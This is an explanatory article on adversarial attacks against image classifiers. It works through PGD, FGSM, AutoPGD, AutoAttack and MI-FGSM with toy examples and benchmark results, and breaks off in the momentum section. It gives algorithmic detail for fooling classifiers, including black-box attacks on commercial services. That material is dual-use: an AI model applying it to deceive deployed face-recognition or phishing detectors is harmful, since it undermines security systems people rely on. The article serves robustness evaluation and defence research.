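# PGD, momentum, genetic and bandit attacks on image classifiers: what access each needs and how strong each is

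## What an attacker is trying to do, and what the attacker may know

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes an image slightly so that the classifier gives it a wrong label, although a person would still recognise what the image shows. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for the altered image. Its experiments on handwritten digits show that these changes differ greatly from random noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where 1 is the full range from black to white, left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still labelled about half of them correctly. Changes of about 0.06, chosen by optimisation, reduced accuracy to zero.

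Researchers build attacks partly to anticipate real adversaries and partly to search for rare failures that random sampling is unlikely to find. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019).

Four attacks from 2017 and 2018 carry out that search in different ways. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the classifier's own gradient. The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) also follows this gradient but adds in the gradients from earlier steps, and its images more often fool other classifiers too. The bandit attack estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs, while GenAttack evolves a population of altered images without using a gradient. All four try to solve nearly the same mathematical problem.

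### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

A classifier takes as input a list of numbers x, one for each colour channel of each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Inception v3, a Google network often used as the target in attack papers, takes 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and its predicted label is the class with the largest probability.

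The loss L(x, y) measures how poorly those probabilities fit the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of y, which is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and looks at how the loss changes with each pixel value. These rates of change form the gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL(x, y). A positive entry means that a small increase in that pixel value raises the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that backpropagation, which supplies the gradients used in training, also computes this one efficiently. Only someone who has the weights can run it.

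### The problem the attacks share

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, the paper that introduced the bandit attack, write the attacker's problem as follows:

maximise L(x′, y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and p is the norm used to measure that change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest shift in any single pixel value, so a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move every value by up to 0.1. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a large shift in one pixel leaves less of the budget for the rest. All values in the altered image must also stay between 0 and 1 for it to remain a valid image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat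 this maximisation as the inner half of a larger problem. The outer half is to train a model whose loss stays low even on the worst allowed image.

The budget is a rough stand-in for the requirement that the true label stay the same. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits do not match real threats well, but defend them on the ground that a model that fails within such a limit will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Those attackers may not use optimisation at all. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, whose creators had relied on simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

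High loss is also a stand-in for a wrong label. With two classes the match is exact, because the classifier gets the label wrong as soon as the correct class's probability drops below one half. With a thousand classes, that probability can fall to 0.01 and still be the largest, so the loss is high but the label is still correct. Some attacks therefore use the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 attacks, uses the margin to state the general problem for attacks that read scores.

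An attack that accepts any wrong label is untargeted. A targeted attack seeks one particular label t, and the problem becomes

minimise L(x′, t) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

With a thousand classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any of the 999 wrong classes, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the one the attacker chose. Success rates for the two goals are therefore not directly comparable.

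Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest change that produces it. Their version measures the average distance between the original and altered images, while the fixed-budget version measures how often the attack succeeds. Most results for the four attacks here use a fixed budget.

### A classifier with three pixels

A toy case makes the role of the norm visible. Take an image of three pixels and a classifier with two classes, whose margin in favour of the correct class is

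m(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.45

The label is correct when m is positive. At x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) the margin is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.30. If the classifier turns margins into probabilities with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the correct class has probability 0.574 and the loss is 0.554. The loss rises as m falls, so the attacker wants to lower m by more than 0.30.

Suppose the budget is 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1 independently of the others, and the best direction for each depends only on the sign of its weight. The attacker therefore lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second, which reduces the margin by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. The new image is (0.4, 0.6, 0.4), and its margin is −0.05, so the label flips.

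If the budget is now 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm, the margin m falls fastest when each pixel moves in proportion to its weight. The drop is 0.1 times the Euclidean length of the weights, or 0.1 × √(4 + 1 + 0.25) ≈ 0.23. The image moves to roughly (0.413, 0.544, 0.478), where the margin is still 0.07. No other change within that budget lowers the margin further, so the label cannot flip.

With a budget of 0.1, the attack in this example succeeds under the ℓ∞ limit but is impossible under the ℓ2 limit. The successful perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.17, well outside the ℓ2 limit. An attacker needs at least 0.086 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.131 in the ℓ2 norm, and neither minimum can be calculated from the other without knowing the weights. The difference between the two norms grows with the size of the image. On Inception v3, changing every value by 0.05 gives a Euclidean distance of about 26. An ℓ2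 budget of 0.05, spread evenly, would change each value by about 0.0001, far less than 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

Budgets in different norms are thus not comparable. Carlini and colleagues note that an attack that stays within 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm may be informative about a defence claimed to resist ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, but it does not refute that claim unless its images also meet the ℓ2 limit.

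In a linear model like this one, the signs of the weights determine the ℓ∞ attack, so a single step finds the best possible image. When Goodfellow and colleagues used this attack on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. They also noted that large images are especially vulnerable because many tiny changes add up. If the weights have an average size of w, the score can shift by ε × w × n, where n is the number of inputs. A deep network is not linear, and its gradient changes as the image changes, so the attack has to search over many steps.

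### What the attacker may know

In the three-pixel case, the attacker had white-box access, meaning they knew the model's architecture and weights (2, −1 and 0.5) and could compute exact gradients. NIST's stricter definition also requires access to the training data, which none of the four attacks needs. Few attackers of a commercial service have its weights, but white-box access still matters because, as Carlini and colleagues observe, a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should withstand one who knows less, while the converse does not hold.

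With score-based access, the attacker can submit images and read the model's probabilities or loss, but cannot see inside the model. For the toy classifier, submitting the original image would return a probability of 0.574 for the correct label, y. Raising the first pixel to 0.51 would return 0.579, which tells the attacker that this pixel counts in favour of y. It makes little difference whether the interface returns a probability or a loss, because the attacker can compute the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability of y.

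An attacker with label-only access would learn nothing from that comparison, because both images get the correct label. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, gives the example of a face-recognition service that answers only "match" or "no match". Some interfaces return scores, but only for the few most likely classes. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) presents attacks for such partial scores and for bare labels, and reports a targeted attack that fooled Google's Cloud Vision service.

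An attacker who has the weights can compute the scores, and one who has the scores can pick out the top label, so an attack built for less access also runs with more. Access to a surrogate is separate from these levels because the surrogate is a different model. The attacker has full access to it and attacks it in place of the target, hoping the resulting images fool the target too. In the toy case, any linear surrogate whose three weights have the same signs as the target's would lead to the same ℓ∞ perturbation, so the transfer attack would work as well as attacking the target directly.

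Adversarial examples transfer less reliably between real models. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial images of digits for one linear classifier and tested them on other models. A second linear classifier, which differed only in how strongly training had penalised large weights, misclassified 87% of them, while a network built on an autoencoder misclassified about 10%.

A pure transfer attack, as *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines the setting, sends no queries to the target while it computes the image. Other attackers have a surrogate and can also query the target. Suya and colleagues put attacks that use both in a separate class, "hybrid".

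The four attacks place themselves as follows.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Use of the target during the search | Goal in the original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Weights of the attacked model | Exact gradients | Untargeted |
| MI-FGSM | Weights of some model, either the target or a surrogate | None, if the attacker uses a surrogate | Both |
| Bandit attack | Loss, or the probability of the correct label | Many queries | Untargeted |
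| GenAttack | Probabilities of all classes | Many queries | Targeted |

MI-FGSM requires full access to a model, because it computes an exact gradient at every step. That model can be the target itself, if the attacker has its weights, or a surrogate that the attacker holds in full. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) presents MI-FGSM as a way to attack a black-box target without knowing its weights or querying it, which requires a surrogate. Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one, but it does not reduce the access required. PGD also works on a surrogate, though how often the resulting images fool the target is an open question.

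Neither the bandit attack nor GenAttack needs a surrogate. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) assumes an attacker who sees the class probabilities but doesn't know the architecture, the weights or the training data. The access each attack needs is a better guide than the label "black-box", which much of the literature applies both to this attacker, who can query the target thousands of times, and to the transfer attacker, who cannot query it at all.

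### Counting queries and successes

A query is one evaluation of the target model on one image. Providers may charge for queries or limit their rate, and a long series of near-identical images may arouse suspicion. Papers therefore often set a query budget, the maximum number of queries per image, and count an attack as a failure if it uses up the budget without succeeding. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) states this convention explicitly. Some attackers have unlimited queries. Suya and colleagues mention a model that runs in an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own machine, where the attacker can query it freely but cannot see the weights.

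The success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack reaches its goal within the budget. It depends on which images are counted. Most authors use only images that the model labels correctly, though Carlini and colleagues note that practice varies. If a model labels 75% of images correctly and the sample includes its mistakes, an untargeted attack that changes nothing has a success rate of 25%.

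Average query counts can also mislead. In the bandit paper, Ilyas and colleagues stop each attack at 10,000 queries and average only over the images on which it succeeded, so an attack that fails on the difficult images can appear to need fewer queries than one that succeeds on them. To address this, they also report each attack's average over only the images on which an older method succeeded.

Unequal access distorts comparisons between attacks more than any of this. Suya and colleagues found papers that compared a new attack with older ones designed for attackers who knew less. In one case, they let the older, apparently weaker attack use surrogate models, and the published ranking reversed.

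## PGD: following the model's own gradient

Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and computes a new gradient before each one, because a deep network's gradient changes as the image changes. It extends an older method that takes only one step.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the 2014 paper of Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient at the original image and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

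x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function replaces each positive entry of the gradient with +1 and each negative entry with −1, so the method discards the sizes of the entries. That looks wasteful, but it follows from the ℓ∞ norm. Write g for the gradient. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

and the attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible. If no pixel value may move by more than α, each term is largest at δᵢ = α · sign(gᵢ), just as only the signs of the weights mattered in the three-pixel case. A pixel with a tiny gradient still moves by the full α, because holding it back would free nothing for the other pixels. The loss rises by about α times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

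Under the ℓ2 norm, changing one pixel more leaves less room to change the others. The sum Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between g and δ, so for a fixed length α it is largest when δ points along the gradient. The best step is therefore α · g/‖g‖₂, which raises the loss by about α‖g‖₂.

Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, derive FGSM from this same rule of choosing the allowed perturbation whose inner product with the gradient is largest. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, call the sign a choice based mostly on experience and add that it matters little in high dimensions. For an attack with an ℓ∞ budget, the derivation gives a firmer reason to use the sign.

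In the three-pixel example, the gradient of the loss at the original image is (−0.851, 0.426, −0.213). A sign step of size 0.05 changes the pixels by (−0.05, 0.05, −0.05), while an ℓ2 step of length 0.05 changes them by about (−0.044, 0.022, −0.011). Both rules remove the effect of the gradient's overall size. This helps because a classifier that is very sure of the correct label has a tiny gradient, and a step proportional to it would hardly move the image. Mądry and colleagues give a related reason for using sign steps on handwritten digits, which is that sign steps make the step size easier to choose.

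FGSM is cheap. It needs one forward pass through the network, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute the gradient. Its weakness is that it relies on the gradient at a single point to predict the loss across the whole budget. Suppose the margin depends on one pixel as

m(d) = 0.05 − 4d + 50d²

where d is the change to that pixel and the budget is 0.1. At d = 0 the margin falls as d grows, so FGSM sets d to 0.1. The margin there is 0.15, three times its original value. Every d between about 0.016 and 0.064 would have flipped the label, and the attack jumped over all of them. In their lecture notes, Mądry and colleagues strongly discourage the use of FGSM for either attack or defence.

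### Many steps inside the budget

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio proposed I-FGSM, the iterative version of FGSM. In lecture slides, Chan (2020) derives it by repeatedly approximating the loss with a linear function at the current image and taking the best small step for that function. Chan also calls this method PGD, but here PGD means the version that Mądry and colleagues used to train and test their networks, which starts at a random point. With an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows.

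1. Add to each pixel value an independent random number between −ε and ε, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by the step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project: replace the image with the nearest one that respects both the budget and the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken T steps.
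6. If time allows, restart from a new random point, and count the attack as successful if any run ends in a wrong label.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line, where Π stands for the projection:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

PGD increases the loss. The "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss, which the attack lowers.

Projection takes very little computation for either norm. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo give both formulas. The images within an ℓ∞ budget form a box, so the attacker can find the nearest allowed image by clipping each value to its allowed interval. The images within an ℓ2 budget form a ball, so the attacker shrinks any change longer than ε to length ε. Take a change of (0.12, −0.03, 0.16) and a budget of 0.1. Clipping gives (0.10, −0.03, 0.10). The original change has a Euclidean length of 0.202, so the ℓ2 projection multiplies every entry by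 0.49 and gives roughly (0.059, −0.015, 0.079). Unlike clipping, shrinking always preserves the direction of the change. An ℓ2 attack also replaces the sign in step 3 with the normalised gradient.

One run of T steps takes T forward and T backward passes, and each restart adds the same number. The most compute-intensive attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on handwritten digits used 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, or 2,000 passes in each direction per image, compared with one for FGSM.

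### The three-pixel image under PGD

For the three-pixel image used earlier, we set an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, and start at the original image instead of a random point to keep the arithmetic simple. Each pixel's gradient has the same sign at every point, so each step lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second.

| Step | Image | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | 0.30 | 0.554 |
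| 1 | (0.45, 0.55, 0.45) | 0.125 | 0.633 |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.60, 0.40) | −0.05 | 0.718 |

The label flips at the second step. A third step would move the image to (0.35, 0.65, 0.35), and the projection would return it to (0.40, 0.60, 0.40). The attack is already at the corner of the box that FGSM reaches in a single step of 0.1, as it must be for a linear model.

A random start can increase the number of steps PGD needs. At (0.53, 0.44, 0.58), which lies within the budget, the margin is 0.46, higher than at the original image. Over four steps it falls to 0.285, 0.11, −0.025 and −0.05. The margin is still positive after two steps, so an attacker who stopped there would report a failure on an image that PGD can break.

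In any PGD configuration, T × α should be at least 2ε, because a pixel value may start at one end of its interval and need to reach the other. Mądry and colleagues attacked their networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. These steps cover 14 units of an interval 16 units wide. Increasing the number of steps to 20 lowered their adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 50.0% to 45.8%. Only about one pixel value in eight starts more than 14 units from the end it needs to reach, so most of the attack's improvement probably comes from the extra gradients rather than the extra reach.

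### The loss around an image

The loss of a deep network can have many separate peaks within the budget, and an attack that climbs the loss may stop at any of them. Some earlier researchers had concluded that the exact problem was intractable and used one-step approximations instead. Mądry and colleagues measured how much the choice of peak matters by attacking an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one on each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10.

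They first ran PGD 20 times on the same image, each time from a uniformly random point in the ℓ∞ box. The loss rose similarly in every run and levelled off after a few steps. They then chose five images from each dataset, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image, and let every run continue until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for a given image and network clustered tightly, without outliers. They were much lower on the adversarially trained networks than on the standard ones.

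The runs nevertheless ended in different places. The final images were about as far apart as two random points in the box, and the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to one another. The loss dipped along the straight line between two final images but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so a step that follows that gradient, as FGSM's does, could not have produced them.

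The loss has many local maxima that are far apart, but the ones PGD finds have nearly equal values. An attacker who cares only about the loss therefore need not worry much about which one a run reaches.

### The conjecture of a universal first-order attack

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these results that first-order attacks, which use only gradients of the loss with respect to the image, will not find significantly higher peaks in the loss than PGD does. If this is right, a network that withstands PGD withstands every first-order attack. They compare this guarantee to cryptography, where a proof of security covers all adversaries with limited computing time. Here the limit is on the kind of information the attacker uses. Most optimisation in machine learning relies on first-order methods, so the guarantee would cover most attacks people are likely to run.

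The evidence comes from PGD itself, so it can't rule out higher peaks that PGD rarely reaches. If one starting point in 100,000 led to a much higher peak, 100,000 independent random starts would still miss it 37% of the time. A region of starting points can also be wide in every dimension and still fill a tiny share of the box. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, so a region spanning half the allowed range of each value fills 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the box, or about one part in 10²³⁶, and random starts would effectively never land in it. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated peaks with much higher loss may exist, but claim that first-order methods have difficulty finding them.

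Runs that reach a similar loss can also end with different labels. When two peaks lie close to the boundary between classes, a slight difference in loss can decide whether the attack succeeds. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, with a budget of 0.3, a single run of 40 steps left 93.2% of test images correctly labelled. Twenty runs of 40 steps left 90.4%, and twenty runs of 100 steps left 89.3%. Restarts found successes that single runs had missed, even though the losses looked uniform on the five sampled images.

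Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later attacked the public versions of both adversarially trained networks with a wider set of methods. On CIFAR-10, two improved versions of PGD and a gradient attack of a different design left accuracies between 44.3% and 44.8%, which is consistent with the conjecture. On MNIST, the two versions of PGD left 90.6%, while Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image and uses no gradients, left 88.6%. This does not contradict the conjecture, which covers only attackers who use gradients. But Mądry and colleagues had also expected networks robust to PGD to be even more robust to attackers without gradients, and their MNIST network was not. The gap is small, under one percentage point when Square Attack is compared with their own attack of 20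 runs and 100 steps.

A mathematical result supports part of the picture, under restrictive assumptions. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) studied projected gradient ascent on a network with one hidden layer, random untrained weights, a squared-error loss and a small ℓ2 budget. They proved that, with high probability, the attack comes close to a local maximum on the surface of the ℓ2 ball, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially as the step size shrinks. This is because the gradient does not vanish inside the ball, so the attack keeps moving outwards, and the surface has no saddle points where it could stall. They also showed that shrinking the inputs and the budget in proportion makes the local maxima more concentrated, which partly explains why the maxima have such similar losses.

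The theorem does not establish how high the maximum is compared with other maxima. It also requires a hidden layer whose width grows as the number of inputs to the power 2.5, which is about 17 million units for a 784-pixel image, up to a constant factor. The theorem assumes the weights of a network before training, but real attacks target trained networks.

### How PGD fails

A particular PGD run may be weak even where a strong gradient attack exists. Croce and Hein attribute these failures to a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, two choices that most users never reconsider.

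A fixed step size can keep PGD from reaching the lowest margin. The curved one-pixel margin from above, 0.05 − 4d + 50d², has its minimum of −0.03 at d = 0.04. Starting from d = 0 with steps of 0.025, PGD moves to 0.025 and then to 0.05. The slope has changed sign there, so the next step returns to 0.025, and the attack keeps alternating between these two points. Both points flip the label here, but on a slightly more robust model, whose lowest margin is just below zero, the same oscillation could miss every adversarial example, no matter how many steps PGD takes.

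Croce and Hein saw a similar plateau in real networks. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. The loss stopped improving after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, and even then the final result was no better. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. The best step size also varied between models, so an evaluator who copies a step size from an earlier paper may overestimate a defence.

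The cross-entropy loss causes trouble of another kind. Networks compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and turn the logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating and normalising them. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. If the network is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so every term is close to 0. On paper this doesn't matter to PGD, which uses only the sign. A computer, however, stores numbers with limited precision. Multiply the margin of the three-pixel classifier by 1,000 and all its decisions stay the same, but the margin at the original image becomes 300 and the probability of the wrong class becomes about 10⁻¹³⁰. The usual single-precision format cannot represent a number that small and stores zero. The sign of zero is zero, and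 PGD doesn't move.

Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. The released model's gradients were zero in almost every entry, a form of gradient masking, so 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradients and made the same attack far more effective, without changing any predicted label.

### AutoPGD and AutoAttack

Their remedy for the fixed step size is AutoPGD, in which the user sets only the number of steps. It begins with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the entire allowed interval in one move, and checks its progress at intervals. With 100 steps the checks fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check AutoPGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

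- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last check, and the best loss found has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack continues from the best image so far. In the one-pixel example, the oscillation raises the loss on only half the steps, so the rule would halve the step size from 0.025 to 0.0125 and restart from d = 0.05, the better of the two points. One step later, d is 0.0375 and the margin is −0.0297, nearly its minimum.

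Under this schedule, the attack first makes large moves for a long period, in which it can cross the box, and then refines locally over shorter and shorter periods. The schedule also adapts to the number of steps available, so with more steps AutoPGD raises the loss more slowly at first but reaches a higher loss by the end.

AutoPGD includes momentum. It first computes an ordinary projected step, then moves the image by 0.75 times that step plus 0.25 times its previous move, and projects again. Croce and Hein added this term to keep some of the previous direction, because the early steps are very large. MI-FGSM instead applies momentum by accumulating gradients.

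For the vanishing gradient they proposed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

The numerator of the DLR loss is the margin. The denominator cancels any rescaling, since multiplying all the logits by 1,000 multiplies both parts equally. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5 at any scale. It lies between −1 and 0 while the predicted label is correct and becomes positive once the label is wrong. The plain negative margin, which Carlini and Wagner had used as a loss, also becomes positive once the label is wrong, but its size changes with the scale of the logits.

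To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the loss, Croce and Hein tested 43 models designed to resist ℓ∞ attacks. They ran six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Every attack used 100 steps and five restarts. The table gives the average robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The PGD column shows PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, the version that most often did best.

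| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | AutoPGD | Models on which AutoPGD beat all six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Negative margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Changing the loss mattered more than changing the algorithm. AutoPGD lowered the average by one or two points compared with well-tuned PGD, whereas replacing cross-entropy lowered it by four to five and a half. Results varied greatly between step sizes, so the average understates the value of automatic steps when the right setting isn't known in advance. AutoPGD did worse than PGD mainly on models where the extreme step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss so badly that ordinary gradient ascent fails, and that PGD with such large steps then acts as a kind of informed random search.

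No single attack was reliable on every model. They therefore combined four into AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any one of them succeeds:

- AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss, in a single run;
- AutoPGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, run once for each of nine wrong classes;
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also run for nine classes;
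- Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries.

Each gradient run takes 100 steps, so the two AutoPGD parts alone can use 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes per image. The targeted runs are included because they nearly always beat untargeted runs with five restarts on CIFAR-10 and on larger sets of photographs. On MNIST the untargeted runs did better, but Square Attack was stronger than both.

Attacks are worth combining because each one can fail badly alone. Across 49 published defences, the targeted DLR version of AutoPGD was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best of the four attacks. The worst gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for AutoPGD with cross-entropy. The 89-point gap came from a CIFAR-10 defence on which the cross-entropy version left 89% accuracy and the DLR version, using the same search algorithm, left none. AutoAttack, which combines all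 four, found a lower accuracy than originally reported for 48 of the 49 defences, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. On the remaining defence, its result was within 0.03 points of a PGD evaluation that had used 180 restarts of 200 steps.

### What a PGD run shows along the way

Most evaluations keep only the final image of each run, but Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step to test whether an attack's path indicates how robust the model is. The study used Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and a network with two convolutional layers. It compared an ordinary model with two models adversarially trained with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. PGD took 20 steps of size ε/4, enough to cross the allowed interval two and a half times. For the accuracy figures below, Durgule ran PGD from three random starts per image and kept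 the result that was worst for the model.

| Model | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained at ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Trained at ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The recorded paths came from single runs at ε = 0.1 on 3,000 correctly labelled images per model. The average loss of the two adversarially trained models rose in nearly the same way, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Because their accuracies at ε = 0.2 nevertheless differ by 60 points, Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably distinguish robust models from weaker ones.

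The comparison mixes two perturbation budgets, though. The loss curves come from ε = 0.1, where the two models' accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar curves. The comparison would need curves recorded at ε = 0.2 to show that models with similar curves can differ greatly in robustness.

After the first step, the average cosine similarity between one gradient and the next was 0.76 in the model trained at 0.1 and 0.20 in the model trained at 0.2. The two models had almost equal accuracy at this budget, but the gradient direction stayed steady in the first and turned sharply in the second. Evidently a model does not need a steady gradient to be robust, so an erratic gradient is not a sign of weakness.

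Durgule found that the models differed most clearly in the step at which an image's label first changed. The ordinary model mostly failed after the first step. In the model trained at ε = 0.1, the failures spread over many steps, and in the model trained at ε = 0.2, many images survived all 20. Both trained models clearly differ from the ordinary one, but the difference between them is less certain. The accuracy figures imply that, under attack at ε = 0.1, about 85% of correctly labeled images survive in the model trained at 0.1 and about 89% in the model trained at 0.2, so most of these images should survive all 20 steps in both models. The study covers one dataset and one small architecture, and Durgule leaves a check with AutoAttack to future work.

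## Momentum: adding up past gradients so that the attack transfers

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can still run PGD on a surrogate and submit the resulting images to the target, but most of them fail. In *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) attacked Inception v3 and tried the images on Inception v4, a later network of the same family. PGD succeeded 99.5% of the time on Inception v3 and 17.3% on Inception v4. FGSM, which takes a single step, succeeded less often on Inception v3 (67.1%) but more often on Inception v4 (26.7%), because PGD's more thorough optimisation against the surrogate made its images less effective against the other network.

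MI-FGSM takes small steps, as I-FGSM does, but addresses this problem by setting each step's direction from a running total of gradients instead of the latest gradient alone.

### The update rule

The attack starts at the original image with a running total g⁰ = 0 and repeats two lines T times:

gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓL(xᵗ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)‖₁

xᵗ⁺¹ = xᵗ + (ε/T) · sign(gᵗ⁺¹)

The first line updates the total. The ℓ1 norm, ‖·‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, so dividing by it gives every new gradient the same overall size. Dong and colleagues normalise because they noticed that the gradient's size varies from step to step. In a two-class classifier like the three-pixel one, the gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, so it is 50 times larger when that probability is 0.5 than when it is 0.01. Without the division, gradients from late in the attack would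 outweigh the early ones, and the total would point in almost the same direction as the latest gradient. Another norm would also work, but with any norm the division is undefined if the computer has rounded the whole gradient to zero.

The decay factor μ sets how quickly old gradients lose weight. A gradient from k steps ago has μᵏ times the weight of the current one, so at μ = 0.5 a gradient three steps old has one eighth the weight. At μ = 1, g is the sum of all normalised gradients. At μ = 0, g is just the current normalised gradient. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so the normalisation has no effect and the rule becomes I-FGSM.

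The second line moves the image. T steps of size ε/T cannot add up to more than ε, so the attacker doesn't need to project the image back into the budget and only has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. A pixel uses its full budget only if all its steps go the same way. In a ten-step attack, a single reversed step leaves it 0.8ε from its original value.

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. For an ℓ2 budget, g/‖g‖₂ replaces sign(g). Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, as in I-FGSM.

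### Where momentum changes the path

The three-pixel classifier is linear, so its gradient never changes direction. The normalised gradient is (−0.571, 0.286, −0.143) at every step. With μ = 1, the total after two steps is twice that, with the same signs. MI-FGSM with a budget of 0.1 and two steps therefore produces the same images as the earlier PGD run.

Momentum makes a difference once the gradient changes direction. Suppose an image has two pixels, the budget and number of steps are the same, and the normalised gradient is (0.7, 0.3) at the original image and (−0.2, 0.8) after the first step. Both attacks first raise both pixels by 0.05. I-FGSM then follows the signs of the new gradient, so it lowers the first pixel back to its original value and raises the second again, for a total change of (0, 0.10). MI-FGSM with μ = 1 adds the two gradients to get (0.5, 1.1). Both entries are positive,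 so it raises both pixels again, for a total change of (0.10, 0.10). Any μ above about 0.29 gives the same result, because the first entry of the sum is 0.7μ − 0.2.

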